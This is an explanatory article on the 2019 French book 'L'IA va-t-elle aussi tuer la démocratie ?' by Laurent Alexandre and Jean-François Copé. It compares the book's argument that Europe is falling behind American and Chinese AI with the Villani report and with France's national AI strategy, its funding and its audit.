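# Jean-François Copé on France and Europe falling behind American and Chinese AI

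## The 2019 book and its two authors

*L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?*, or "Will AI kill democracy too?", is a French book on artificial intelligence (AI) and politics by Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and internet entrepreneur, and Jean-François Copé, a former centre-right minister and party leader. The Paris publisher JC Lattès released it on 30 January 2019. The 150-page book contains two separate texts. In the first, Alexandre warns that power over AI has passed to American and Chinese technology companies and that Europe is in danger. In the second, Copé replies with a defence of politics.

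The AI they had in mind was much more limited than the AI of 2026. In early 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, the term mostly meant machine learning, in which programmers feed a computer large amounts of data and train it to detect patterns. A computer trained this way could spot a cancer in a medical image, translate a page or, as Google's AlphaGo did in 2016, beat the best players of the board game Go.

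### Copé and Alexandre

Copé is a career politician. He studied at Sciences Po and at the École nationale d'administration, the school that for decades trained France's senior civil servants. In 1995 he became mayor of Meaux, a town of about 60,000 people east of Paris, and he has held the office since, except from 2002 to 2005. Under President Jacques Chirac he was the government's spokesman and then, from 2004 to 2007, minister for the budget. He then led the deputies of the Union for a Popular Movement (UMP), the main centre-right party at the time, and was the party's president from 2012 to 2014. The party became The Republicans in 2015, and in 2016 Copé came last in its presidential primary, with 0.3% of the vote.

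Copé noted in the declaration of interests he filed as mayor that his seat in the National Assembly had ended in June 2017. So when the book appeared, he was running a town and practising business law, and had no vote on any national AI budget.

Les Rencontres Économiques' speaker profile, *Jean-François Copé*, describes him as a strong advocate of economic liberalism who wants lower taxes and lower public spending. French politicians who want Europe to catch up in AI tend to call for industrial strategy, the deliberate use of public money, purchasing and rules to build up chosen industries, which does not obviously fit with those views. That profile and the World Policy Conference's *Jean-François Copé* both credit him with a particular interest in AI, but the only evidence either offers is the 2019 book. His earlier books dealt with local finance, party politics and the First World War.

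Alexandre had by then made AI his main public subject. He is a urological surgeon who co-founded Doctissimo, a French health information website. Neither he nor Copé came to the subject from AI research. In 2017 JC Lattès published Alexandre's *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of the Intelligences"), on the contest between human and artificial intelligence. Nicolas Miailhe (2018) interviewed him soon afterwards in *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique*, where Alexandre gave a severe verdict on how far the Europeans had fallen behind. He had therefore made part of the 2019 book's warning at least ten months before it came out.

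### Who wrote what

JC Lattès's promotional summary divides the book's themes between the two men and gives the geopolitical ones to Alexandre. According to the summary, he argues that the internet, once expected to spread democracy, has become a tool of disinformation and police control. Power now lies with Washington and its technology companies (GAFA), and with the Chinese Communist Party and its own (BATX). He expects "cognitive capitalism", his name for an economy based on knowledge, AI and large stores of data, to change the ranking of nations. The summary then describes a Europe in peril and a France that does not react.

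In the publisher's summary, Copé answers Alexandre that politics has to matter more than ever, because somebody must regulate what human beings can now do to nature and to themselves. The publisher's examples are genetic manipulation, embryo selection, AI, and joining neurons to transistors. This subject is much wider than AI, and Copé's part does not mention America, China or Europe. The summary attributes the line about Europe being in peril to Alexandre, not Copé, and the wording is the publisher's.

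Alexandre's own words are in the interview with Miailhe and in Alexandre (2019), an article he wrote that spring for *The Progressive Post*, a European political magazine. Copé's own words are harder to find. His reply is in his half of the book. The organisers wrote the conference profiles, and the declaration he filed himself covers only offices and pay.

The book was also often credited to Alexandre alone. The author's note beneath his article lists it as his latest book without mentioning Copé. So does the short biography *Laurent Alexandre*, from The Progressive Post, where the editors add that no translation exists. *La France a lancé une plateforme d'exploitation des données de santé* does credit Copé, in an article for doctors in Le Quotidien du Médecin about a health data platform discussed below.

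### GAFAM and BATX

GAFAM stands for Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft. JC Lattès's summary uses the shorter GAFA, which leaves out Microsoft. GAFA was the more common form in French newspapers for some years, but foreign readers needed it explained. The editor of Watching America's *Obama, Artificial Intelligence and French Politics* (2016), an English version of a French article, added a note spelling it out.

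The acronym's omission of Microsoft matters for France because Microsoft makes the products French officials are most likely to be using. Latombe and Chatelain (2026), in *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique*, the report of a National Assembly inquiry, found that French ministries rely on three American suppliers for their general software: Oracle for databases, VMware for running many virtual computers on one machine, and Microsoft for operating systems and office programs. Even the five-letter version, which includes Microsoft, is becoming dated because it leaves out OpenAI, which Latombe and Chatelain describe as another giant in the making.

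BATX, the Chinese counterpart, stands for Baidu (search), Alibaba (online shopping), Tencent (messaging and games) and Xiaomi (phones). Some French writers add an H for Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment.

*La stratégie européenne pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a report by four French senators (Gattolin, Kern and colleagues, 2019), explains why search engines and online shops lead in AI. Machine learning needs data, and these companies had been collecting it from billions of users for years. Their profits paid for computers, the best researchers and promising young AI firms. Buying these firms strengthened their own laboratories and removed competitors. Once ahead, they could make their own technology the standard for everyone else. In China, the companies had a home market of 750 million internet users and a government that gave them access to those users' data, but China depended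 on the United States for the most powerful processors.

### Digital sovereignty

French politicians discuss this as *souveraineté numérique*, or digital sovereignty, which is the ability of a state or the European Union to run and regulate its digital systems without depending on foreign companies or governments. Definitions vary. Gérard Longuet (2019), in the Senate inquiry report *Le devoir de souveraineté numérique*, wanted to preserve an autonomous capacity to assess, decide and act. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, Emmanuel Marcovitch of the Court of Auditors, which audits the French state, defined it more plainly as how much control the state has over the digital technology it uses for its own needs. Marcovitch's definition is easier to test, because one can count the ministries that run on foreign software.

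The national platform for health data is a good example of what dependence means in practice. France set it up in 2019 to open medical data to researchers, and chose Microsoft to host it. Latombe and Chatelain explain that under the Cloud Act, an American law of 2018, American authorities with a warrant in a criminal investigation can require an American company to hand over data on its servers, wherever the servers are. A French patient's data could be stored in France, under French and European privacy law, and an American court could still order Microsoft to produce it. Microsoft would then face contradictory obligations under two legal systems. The arrangement carries this risk even if no American court ever makes such an order. Latombe and Chatelain judged the choice of Microsoft a failure on both data protection and performance, and by July 2026 they could report that the exit from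 Microsoft was at last taking shape.

The example also shows that sovereignty and leadership in AI are different. France could have kept its medical data on French servers without leading in AI, and a French company could build an excellent AI system and still run it on American machines. Alexandre warns mainly about leadership, while much of the French debate on sovereignty has been about hosting, software and data. In 2026 Latombe and Chatelain still treated AI in the ministries as the start of a new dependence on top of the old ones.

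### France in early 2019

When the book came out, France had had an AI strategy for ten months. President Emmanuel Macron presented it on 29 March 2018, drawing on a report that the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani (2018) had written for the prime minister. According to Gattolin and colleagues, the strategy provided €1.5 billion over Macron's five-year term, including €700 million for research, and planned to create a small network of AI institutes, double the number of students trained in AI, and let public researchers spend half their time with a private employer instead of a fifth. In November 2018 ministers added a research strategy that aimed to put France among the world's top five countries in AI expertise.

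The sum comes to about €300 million a year, while Amazon alone spent $16 billion on research and innovation in 2017. Amazon's figure, however, covers all its research, not only AI. A fairer comparison, which the senators took from the consultancy McKinsey, is private investment in AI in 2016: €2.4 to €3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5 to €9.7 billion in Asia, and €12.1 to €18.6 billion in North America. By those figures, North American companies were investing five or six times as much as European ones.

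The book, whose title is a question about whether AI will kill democracy "too", came out that winter during the yellow vest protests. The movement had begun in November 2018 over fuel taxes and widened into a revolt against the government, with marches every Saturday. Verdier's *La destitution du peuple* (2022), an essay on the political language of those years, uses the Saturday marches as its example of how words such as liberty, democracy and dictatorship came back into everyday use, on placards.

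Gattolin and his three colleagues presented their report to the Senate's committee on European affairs on 31 January, the day after the book was published. The timing was a coincidence, since the committee had set up their working group in October 2017, but the report has a lot in common with Alexandre's argument. The senators called Europe a colony of the digital world and did not want it to become a colony of AI as well. They regretted that Europe had no real industrial policy and asked for an "important project of common European interest" in AI, a legal exception that lets several member states jointly subsidise an industry when EU competition rules would normally forbid it. The committee adopted the proposal unanimously.

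Its members disagreed about how bad Europe's position was. André Reichardt said Europe was responsible for its own damaging delay, and doubted that European ethics would be much of an asset against China. Colette Mélot answered that Europe was not behind, though it had to keep moving. Benoît Huré thought the problem was less technology than member states' failure to coordinate. Several of them wanted AI to be a theme of the European elections that May. Véronique Guillotin, who saw populism rising and a shortage of European projects, suggested that a Europe of AI might follow the Europe of coal. So in the week the book appeared, some senators already believed Europe was falling behind, and others disputed it.

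On 19 March 2019, seven weeks after the book came out, Bruno Retailleau (2019) asked for an inquiry into digital sovereignty on behalf of the senators from Copé's own party, the Republicans, in *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête*. The dates alone do not prove that the book played any part in the request. The Senate opened the inquiry in April with Longuet as rapporteur, and he delivered his report in October after 39 full hearings.

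The government was moving in the same direction, for reasons that went beyond technology. Bruno Le Maire (2019), the economy minister, wrote that spring that Europe was caught between a China sure of its strength and an American ally that had become "at best indifferent, at worst threatening". He recalled Xi Jinping's remark in Paris a few days earlier that China had built in forty years what had taken the West three centuries. In a September speech to the Senate, featured in CIO's trade-press dossier *La souveraineté numérique, un enjeu majeur trop négligé*, Le Maire said that France's national sovereignty depended on its capacity to build digital sovereignty.

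## Alexandre's warning about Europe and Copé's reply

In a 2017 interview with Miailhe, published in English as *The Geopolitics of AI and Robotics*, Alexandre said AI had progressed quickly because huge databases, faster computers and machine-learning algorithms had arrived together, mainly from American and Chinese companies. He expected the production of intelligence to become the source of every kind of power. He thought whoever controlled the best AI would win in every industry, from cars to banking and farming, and could also paralyse an enemy's economy and army.

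Alexandre thought Europe had misunderstood what sort of company makes AI. The French had assumed that it would come from IT service firms, whose engineers write code. He expected it to come from consumer platforms, which collect data from enormous numbers of people and which Europe lacked. He cited Atos, a French IT company that he considered successful but too far from the end user to gather enough data. Nocetti (2019), in *Intelligence artificielle et politique internationale*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, also wrote that success in AI depended less on the length of the code than on the size of the databases.

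### Users, data and money

The argument about data is that an early lead reinforces itself. People who use a search engine or an app leave a record of what they typed, bought or clicked. Engineers improve the product by training AI on those records. The better product attracts more users, who leave more records and bring in more money. The company spends that money on researchers and on buying smaller firms, which improve the product again. A latecomer starts with few users, so it has little data and a worse product, and few people switch to it.

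Alexandre told Miailhe that Europe exports its best researchers and then imports AI through the apps on its phones. He gave the example of Yann LeCun, a Frenchman educated in France who was directing AI research at Facebook. In *Le capitalisme cognitif et l'agression de la démocratie*, Alexandre (2019) added that populist voters want ministers and senior officials to earn less, and that this lets technology companies hire the people a state would need to regulate them.

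The full loop is a reconstruction. In the interview and the article, Alexandre makes the claims about data, wealth and talent, but he does not say that better AI attracts more users or that large companies use their profits to buy smaller ones. The four senators who reported in January 2019 did describe large companies buying smaller ones. The loop depends on the assumption that better AI attracts more users.

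### What ten times the data is worth

More data usually improve a machine-learning system, but each addition tends to help less than the one before. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that a system's error rate depends on its data like this:

error = c × D^(−0.1)

Here D is the amount of data and c is a constant. If D grows tenfold, the error is multiplied by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, so it falls by about 21%. A system that used to get 10 answers in 100 wrong now gets 7.9 wrong. With a hundred times the original data it gets 6.3 wrong, and halving the error to 5 takes about a thousand times the original data.

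Suppose an American company has ten times as much data as a European rival. The European system would make about 26% more mistakes. In self-driving cars, that disadvantage might decide which company gets to sell at all. But the European company could close the gap without more data if its engineers found a training method that cut errors by 21%. The gap would also stay at 26% as long as both companies' data grew at the same rate.

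The lead widens only if users react strongly to quality. Suppose that each year's data replace the last year's, that data are proportional to users, and that a system with 1% fewer errors attracts roughly k% more users. If k is 5, a company with ten times its rival's data ends up with only about three times as many users, so its data advantage falls to about three to one the next year and keeps shrinking. If k is 10, the advantage stays at ten to one. It grows only if k is above 10. With k at 15, it reaches about 32 to one in a single year.

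These numbers are made up, but in general, the faster the returns to data diminish, the more sensitive users must be to quality for the loop to lock in a winner. Users may be that sensitive where switching is free and everybody wants the best answer, as with search engines. They are probably less sensitive where an employer has chosen the software. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, which gives its owner a lasting lead that has little to do with the quality of its AI.

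Data alone may not give a lasting lead. Nocetti called control of data a fundamental advantage in the global competition, but listed it alongside algorithms, 5G networks, computing power and semiconductors, and saw states competing for control of each. Alexandre also named computers and algorithms at the start of his interview, but he explained Europe's weakness almost entirely in terms of data.

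The financial half of the loop is stronger, because a rich company can hire researchers whether or not more data still improve its products. In *La compétition mondiale de l'intelligence artificielle*, Thibout (2019), of the Paris think tank IRIS, emphasised money and engineers. He wrote that the GAFAM had concentrated the sector's investment, innovations, most advanced technology and best engineers in their own hands, and did not include data in the list. Their combined sales came to $700 billion in 2018, and in 2017 they spent more than $70 billion on research and development of all kinds. He doubted that France, or Germany with its €3 billion until 2025, could compete with Chinese money or the American lead in technology. Google had also opened about a dozen AI research centres outside the United States, some in Europe, so a French researcher could join an American company without leaving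 the continent.

### Whether AI favours authoritarian states

In his 2019 article, Alexandre wrote that AI is made almost exclusively from personal data about how people behave. He argued that this helps the technology companies, but helps the Chinese government even more because it watches its citizens on a huge scale. In his view, a technology was giving authoritarian regimes an economic and organisational advantage for the first time in modern history, and this damaged liberal democracy's standing as a model. He called China's mix of technology and politics a dazzling success and expected its long-term vision to prove superior to a liberal system in crisis.

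Some of Thibout's evidence on China fits this. The Communist Party set the strategy and the companies carried it out. The government put Baidu in charge of the national programme on self-driving vehicles, Alibaba in charge of smart cities and Tencent in charge of medical imaging. The firm YaTrans supplied its speech translation tool to the Ministry of State Security and to the governments of Tibet and Xinjiang. A state that watches its people closely buys many such products and also provides data.

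China's long-term vision is harder to find. According to Thibout, China's leaders gave AI little weight until 2016, when AlphaGo, built by a British subsidiary of Google, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game closely tied to Chinese history and military thought. The national plan followed in July 2017, with a budget of $22 billion, due to rise to $60 billion by 2025. On this account, the Chinese were reacting to a shock from abroad. Nocetti dates their ambitions to a 2014 speech in which the prime minister, Li Keqiang, backed private venture capital, start-ups and incubators. If he is right, China owed part of its rise to private investors, which democracies also have.

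Thibout also thought China's way of directing industry was similar to that of the United States during the Cold War. So some of what Alexandre took for an advantage of authoritarian rule may be open to any state that funds and steers its companies, including a democracy. A democracy could not copy the surveillance, but the value of surveillance data depends on the task. Millions of images from street cameras help train a system that recognises faces, but do much less for one that reads scans or translates French.

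American technology companies are also less closely aligned with their government than the phrase "Washington and its GAFA", from the publisher's summary of Alexandre and Copé, suggests. Thibout pointed out that Google opened an AI centre in Beijing in December 2017, when relations between the two governments had already deteriorated badly, and that Amazon and Microsoft announced similar centres in Shanghai in September 2018. The American government did not stop them. At home, the five companies spent more than $64 million on lobbying in 2018, and 81% of their lobbyists had previously worked in the White House, Congress, a department or an agency. Thibout concluded that the companies had become actors in international relations in their own right. Europe could therefore depend on American companies whose interests sometimes differed from those of the American state.

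### Who was to blame

Alexandre blamed Europeans. He told Miailhe that the technology companies had not plotted or cheated. "The giants are excelling and we're lousy," he said. In his view, governments and regulators, including France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had failed for twenty years to see that a revolution was under way. They had protected consumers and policed competition but had never really tried to create a large single market for data, so a European company faced 28 separate sets of rules. Part of this complaint would soon be out of date, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would replace most of the national laws with a single text from May 2018, though each country would keep its own authority.

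Alexandre saw Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, as a symbol of the problem because Juncker had boasted of not owning a smartphone. To create European digital giants, Alexandre wanted leaders who understood technology, freedom for European companies to build and exploit databases on an industrial scale, and a radical change in education. He rejected protectionism and complained that when the French talked about Google, they mainly asked where it paid its taxes.

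By 2019 he was gloomier about some of these remedies. He had agreed in the interview that education was half of the solution, but in the article he predicted that it would "disappoint a lot", since it had never been shown to raise intellectual ability. He asked for as much research into teaching as into cancer. He also wrote that taxes, competition law and patent law no longer worked under cognitive capitalism. The companies whose excellence he had admired now gave their owners so much political power that he called it an invisible coup d'état.

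A company can be both excellent and dangerous, but the two complaints lead to opposite policies. A government will loosen the rules on data if it wants European giants and tighten them if it fears giants. Alexandre did not say in the article which concern should come first.

Thibout agreed that European states had become dependent but gave nearly the opposite reason. He argued that they had handed their skills and industrial base to private companies, first domestic and then foreign, because they believed the state should withdraw from most economic activity. He cited Italy, which put Diego Piacentini, a former executive of Apple and Amazon, in charge of its digital policy from 2016 to 2018. Piacentini looks very much like the technically literate leader Alexandre wanted, but Thibout saw him as a sign of how far the companies had entered the state.

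Nocetti disagreed with Alexandre about privacy. He wanted the EU to govern AI in its own way, following the example of its personal data policy, which Alexandre blamed for Europe's weakness. Nocetti also wrote that sensationalist essays had turned many different techniques into a single thing, and he wanted to avoid both "declinist" readings and promises of a better world. Alexandre, who called AI a cluster bomb for liberal democracy, is an obvious example of the declinist view. Thibout described states' efforts to acquire AI as the product of a fantasy about what it could do.

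Nocetti expected international rivalry to depend more on differences in how widely countries adopted AI than on the technology's growing sophistication. If so, Europe could do reasonably well with systems built elsewhere, provided its hospitals, offices and factories adopted them quickly. It would still depend on the systems' makers, and this is the part of Alexandre's warning that holds up best.

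### Copé's answer

The publisher's summary of Alexandre and Copé's book ends its account of Alexandre's text with the verdict that politics, Copé's own profession, is guilty. Copé replies that politics must matter more than ever, and he calls for more than regulation. In his view, politics would decide the future of humanity by controlling our godlike power over nature and ourselves. He wants precise initiatives at every level on genetic manipulation, embryo selection, AI and links between neurons and transistors. The summary ends with the claim that we must save politics in order to save mankind.

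Alexandre had already discussed every item on that list. His 2019 article opens with genetic modification, embryo selection and the "à la carte" baby. In the interview he spent much of his time on brain implants such as those planned by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and predicted that the struggle for power would eventually move from territory into the network linking human brains to AI. Copé seems to have responded to Alexandre's points about what technology might do to human beings, but not to his warning about what American and Chinese companies might do to Europe.

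The two men were closer than the warning-and-reply format implies, since Alexandre also wanted to save democracy through politics, though with different politicians. They differed more on whether politics could do this. Alexandre thought that reaching consensus and passing laws was too slow to keep pace with so many shocks at once. He told Miailhe that competition between companies and between states made it impossible to halt research. When Musk called for strong American regulation, several Silicon Valley bosses immediately replied that it would leave the field to China. Copé's statement that politics must regulate does not answer this objection, at least as the publisher reports it.

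His answer works better for biology than for AI. The French parliament can forbid a procedure in French clinics no matter who made the equipment. With AI it has to deal with foreign suppliers, and Thibout thought many states could obtain the technology only with the express agreement of the companies that controlled it. A regulator can still set conditions for selling to French customers, but it has less power over foreign suppliers than it would have over a domestic industry.

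No interview or excerpt from 2019 has turned up in which Copé gives his own views on investment in AI, researchers leaving France, data, European industrial strategy or digital sovereignty. Nor have any remarks on AI from the two conferences that credit him with an interest in it. His half of the book may cover all of these subjects, since a few lines of publisher's copy are weak evidence of what a text that long contains. But Copé wrote it as a reply, so there is no reason to assume that he shared Alexandre's views on subjects where his own haven't been found.

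### Copé on technology before and after 2019

Copé had already written about the digital world in *Le sursaut français* ("The French Awakening"), the 2016 book with which he returned to national politics. According to a review in Revue Politique, he traced French unease to two rapid changes, the arrival of digital technology and the emergence of a multipolar world, which together had upset people's relationship to health, work, religion, the state and information. In his view, many other countries had tried to adapt and to use the changes for their own development, while France had frozen, "in a word, panicked". He also blamed a national dislike of risk and failure.

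This differs considerably from Alexandre's argument but does not contradict it. Both men thought that the outside world had changed fast and that France had reacted badly, but Copé was describing the country's state of mind and did not treat AI companies as the cause. He also noticed that the French blamed politicians of both left and right for the country's unease and called them incapable, much the same accusation his co-author made three years later.

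The remedies in the review combine conventional economic liberalism with a firm approach to law and order. Copé wanted to govern by decree, let companies change working rules by referendum, end jobs for life in the civil service, give every 16-year-old a business registration number, and launch a "Marshall Plan" for security and justice. The reviewer lists no policy on AI, data or the technology industry.

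His next known statement on AI dates from 2026, and it is doubtful. Plon published his *Quand les populistes trahissent le peuple* ("When Populists Betray the People") on 9 April that year, according to AgoraVox's *Le bon sens de Jean-François Copé* (2026). Four days later the magazine Causeur ran a hostile article about him. According to the translated summary in Ground News' *Why Cope Discredits Himself by Insulting Populists* (2026), the magazine reported him as saying that he fears AI more than the Islamisation of France.

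This wording can't be reliably attributed to Copé, because it comes from one opponent, in translation, and the original sentence has not turned up. Ground News warns that no other outlet carried the story and that the magazine has a low rating for factual accuracy. It is also unclear whether Copé is supposed to have written the sentence in the book or said it while promoting the book. The same summary quotes him on the radio station RTL saying that it was "too late" to ban the Islamic veil in public. RTL's *Toute l'actualité Jean-François Copé* lists an interview with him on 8 April, the day before publication, but its headline is about keeping his party apart from the far-right National Rally.

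If Copé did say it, the remark would fit his 2019 reply, in which AI is one of several powers that politics must control. It would not mean he agreed with Alexandre about Europe, because someone can fear AI's effects on jobs, elections or the human body without considering who owns it. RTL's headlines about him between September 2025 and September 2026 deal with President Macron's resignation, the local elections, the divisions in his party and the National Rally, and none mentions AI. On 1 November 2026, while still promoting the book, he told the television channel BFMTV that France was caught between the closing jaws of the far right and the far left.

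## The Villani report compared with the book

When the book came out, the French government already had an official account of the country's weakness in AI in the Villani report, which was behind Macron's 2018 strategy. Villani worked on it from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018 with a full-time team of seven. They travelled to places including Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin, London and Tel Aviv, and consulted hundreds of experts and thousands of citizens. Villani called the report *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*. *Sens* means both "direction" and "meaning", and he wanted the state to give AI both.

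### A digital colony

Villani described an American and Chinese duopoly, with Israel, Canada and the United Kingdom some way behind. China had announced in July 2017 that it would build an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030. The American digital giants were together worth $2,200 billion on the stock market, compared with $1,500 billion for all the companies in the CAC 40, the main French share index. In France, American platforms received nearly 80% of visits to the 25 most popular websites in one month. Russia and China kept most of their users' data at home. Villani attributed this to their governments, which had deliberately built up domestic companies through trade policy, public purchasing and direct support.

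Villani wrote in his introduction that France and Europe could already pass for "colonies numériques" (digital colonies) in many respects. Later he treated this as a status Europe could still avoid, provided it had a data policy that aimed at sovereignty. He took the phrase from a 2013 report by the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly, so it had been in use in the French parliament for almost six years when Alexandre's warning appeared. As examples of dependence, Villani cited the French education ministry's agreement with Microsoft and the domestic intelligence service's use of software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA.

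He was most pessimistic about chips, writing that European companies had abandoned advanced digital semiconductors and that the lag looked hard to make up. But he rejected the idea that Europe could only follow Silicon Valley, and did not think it necessarily needed a "European Google" to matter in AI.

### What Villani proposed

Villani put data first in his plan, as Alexandre did in his argument. Villani thought the big platforms had won the competition for personal data, but that Europe still had a chance in the next one, for data from particular sectors such as health and transport. Hospitals collect scans without needing popular software, so a late start matters less there than in internet search.

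The obstacle was that companies kept such data to themselves. In an EU-funded survey in 2017, about 90% of firms said they did not share data with other companies. Villani used self-driving cars to show how this held them back. A carmaker's system has to handle every kind of weather and the different ways people drive in Paris and Mumbai, so no manufacturer can collect data on every situation alone. He wanted firms in the same sector to pool their data, with the state as a trusted intermediary, and thought the state might force them to open some data of general interest.

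Villani wanted industrial policy to concentrate on health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. Each sector would have a shared platform with data, software and computing power, and companies could temporarily test products under lighter rules. Public bodies were spending nearly €70 billion a year on purchases, and he wanted more of that money to support European industry and new products.

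Villani proposed a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, called 3IA, to stop researchers leaving public laboratories. The institutes would have very little paperwork and offer large salary supplements. He thought it was unrealistic to try to match what Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft paid, but said doubling early-career salaries was the least that was needed. He also wanted France to train three times as many people in AI within three years.

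Villani also asked for a supercomputer for AI research, but he underestimated how much computing power AI would soon need. He wrote that projects needing thousands of graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI systems, were fairly rare, and that dozens would be enough for the great majority. That was a fair description of research in 2018, but the language models behind ChatGPT, which came out less than five years later, needed thousands.

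On jobs, Villani pointed to a flaw in how France pays for vocational training. Employers contribute in proportion to their payroll, so a software firm with few staff can capture much of the value in the car industry and pay almost nothing towards retraining car workers. He suggested negotiations over how to share the value among all the companies involved, and a public laboratory to test schemes for the workers most at risk.

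His chapter on ethics dealt with everyday algorithms and left aside "speculative" threats to humanity's existence. He wanted sworn public experts with the power to audit these algorithms, a compulsory study of the risk of discrimination, and a national ethics committee.

### What the government adopted

President Macron presented his strategy three weeks after the mission ended. The first full public account of the strategy's progress is in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), the record of a parliamentary hearing on 26 September 2019. Pailhès, whose post of national coordinator Villani had recommended, tracked some sixty actions in a spreadsheet. He said the €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2022 included, besides the research money, about €400 million for the armed forces and €290 million for the economy.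 Most of the rest was for public services, including health.

The government also adopted the 3IA institutes. An international jury chose Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse in April 2019 and turned down Paris-Saclay, which had an international reputation as one of the best AI centres in France. Each research chair came with €250,000 to €1 million. Pailhès admitted that the best-known researchers in the United States or Canada could get chairs worth €5 million to €20 million.

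The government aimed to double the number of AI students, a less ambitious goal than Villani's. Eighteen months later Pailhès could not say how many there were. AI master's programmes had risen from about 18 in 2015 to 35 in 2018, but he credited much of the increase to students, universities and employers.

### The figures at the 2019 hearing

Pailhès told the Assemblée nationale hearing that the Chinese government was investing about $13.5 billion in AI over three years. That is $4.5 billion a year, nearly 14 times France's €300 million (about $330 million at the exchange rate of the time).

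The comparison is rough. The Chinese figure came from the French newspaper La Tribune, and Thibout gave a much higher one, $22 billion, for the Chinese national plan. The French figure covers only the extra money that came with the strategy and, as Pailhès himself pointed out, leaves out the ordinary budgets of universities and public laboratories. China also has about 20 times as many people as France, so France's extra spending per person was higher, at roughly $5 a year against $3. That doesn't help a French laboratory compete with a Chinese one, but it suggests that France's problem was its size more than a lack of effort, which is an argument for acting with other European countries.

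The other figure was the number of people with a doctorate who could work on AI, about 22,000 worldwide in 2017, most of them in California, China, New York and London. Pailhès took it from a study by Jean-François Gagné, the head of the Canadian company Element AI. Pailhès did not explain how Gagné had decided who could work on AI or say how many of them were in France, and the count leaves out the many engineers without a doctorate. Still, it shows how few people the governments and companies were competing for.

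Pailhès thought that the loss of researchers to foreign companies had slowed since March 2018, but had no figures. He preferred that Google and Facebook open laboratories in Paris, because a researcher who stayed in the city might later start a company or return to a university. Villani, who was at the hearing, wanted the government to measure France against its rivals as well as its own plan. He mentioned Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese AI specialist who was telling audiences around the world that the United States and China were about to win the race, and that China would later win it alone. Villani said the situation would be worrying if France advanced but its competitors advanced much faster, which is close to Alexandre's view.

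### The report and the book side by side

Neither Alexandre nor Copé is known to have commented on the Villani report. Alexandre's interview with Miailhe took place before Villani had finished the report. The table uses that interview, Alexandre's 2019 article and the publisher's summary of the book. An empty cell means no statement is known.

| | Villani | Alexandre | Copé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The United States and China dominate; France and Europe resemble digital colonies | American and Chinese companies excelled while European governments missed a revolution | |
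| Data | Pool sector data and keep strong privacy rules | Let European companies build databases on an industrial scale | |
| Talent | Create institutes, double starting pay, triple the number trained | Europe exports its best researchers; it needs leaders who understand technology | |
| Money | Use public purchasing and fund research and computing | Taxes no longer work under cognitive capitalism | |
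| National or European scale | European, starting with France and Germany | European digital giants and a single market for data | |
| Role of the state | Set a direction, because the market alone will not secure independence | Create the conditions for giants, without protectionism | Regulate AI, genetic manipulation and other powers over human beings |

Villani and Alexandre agreed on most of the diagnosis but disagreed about privacy. Alexandre blamed European regulators for protecting consumers instead of building a market. Villani thought that if the General Data Protection Regulation had existed twenty years earlier, Facebook, Amazon and Google would probably have found Europe harder to enter, and European companies would have had time to develop rival services. He offered no evidence for this, and the same rules would have applied to European start-ups, which had less money for lawyers.

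The national health data platform, the best-known attempt to pool data as Villani wanted, partly supports both men. The Court of Auditors (Cour des comptes) found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the platform had run very slowly. Each research project needed its own authorisation, and delays at the national health insurance fund could push the wait past six months. This is the kind of obstacle Alexandre complained about. But the government had also chosen an American host, and the row over that choice held the platform back for years. In January 2022 the government gave up asking the data protection authority to let the platform hold a copy of the main health databases, because it expected a refusal.

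Copé's call for politics to regulate AI is closest to Villani's chapter on ethics. Villani specified who should inspect an algorithm and when, but the few known lines of Copé's reply are less detailed.

### An "Airbus of AI"

From 2018 the German economy minister, Peter Altmaier, promoted an "Airbus of AI", a joint European company modelled on the aircraft maker. The main argument for such a company was its size. At the Assemblée nationale hearing, the senator Stéphane Piednoir argued that European countries had far more power together, and cited the Franco-German plan for an "Airbus of batteries".

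Pailhès gave figures that support this case, though he did not use them that way. The French cloud company OVH was one-twentieth the size of Amazon's cloud business, and both were growing by 30% a year. At those rates OVH would stay at one-twentieth of Amazon's size, while the absolute gap would nearly quadruple in five years. To catch up in ten years, OVH would have to grow by about 75% a year while Amazon continued at 30%. Few companies manage that without a merger or a great deal of outside money.

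The objection to an Airbus of AI was that nobody knew what it would make, whereas the original built airliners. Pailhès said the idea still had no definition and might mean a company, a joint project or a common request for EU money, and that opinions in Germany varied on how far it had got. Villani found the concept unclear but more than a slogan. Pailhès was also wary of repeating earlier initiatives that had not fully succeeded, such as the sovereign cloud. It had assumed that one supplier would be enough, but the market was open and the state could not tell companies which supplier to choose.

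Villani's position in 2018 was in between. He wanted a public-private partnership to help a European cloud company grow, but he did not want to copy Google. Experts had told him that only OVH seemed able to compete internationally. He thought transport was ready for a European project, since France and Germany had large carmakers. In health, defence and energy, national laws differed so much that each country would have to organise its own industry first. For Pailhès, the nearest equivalent to an Airbus was a supercomputer that several European countries were planning to build together. It had a clear specification, a billion billion operations a second, and EU rules allowed the governments to subsidise it.

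### What the strategy achieved

In its audit, published in November 2025, the Cour des comptes found that the state had planned to spend €1.527 billion in the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, and had committed €1.272 billion. These figures are approximate because the ministries had not kept rigorous accounts. Research received €588 million, more than the €445 million the auditors found in the original plan. The economy received €114 million instead of €390 million. None of the €128 million planned for higher education below doctoral level was committed.

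The strategy worked best in research. In 2023 the Court concluded that prioritising research had kept France from falling behind in the field. In 2025 it reported that the four 3IA institutes had brought together more than 500 researchers and, in four years, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. These figures are estimates by Inria, the national computer science institute that coordinated the research programme.

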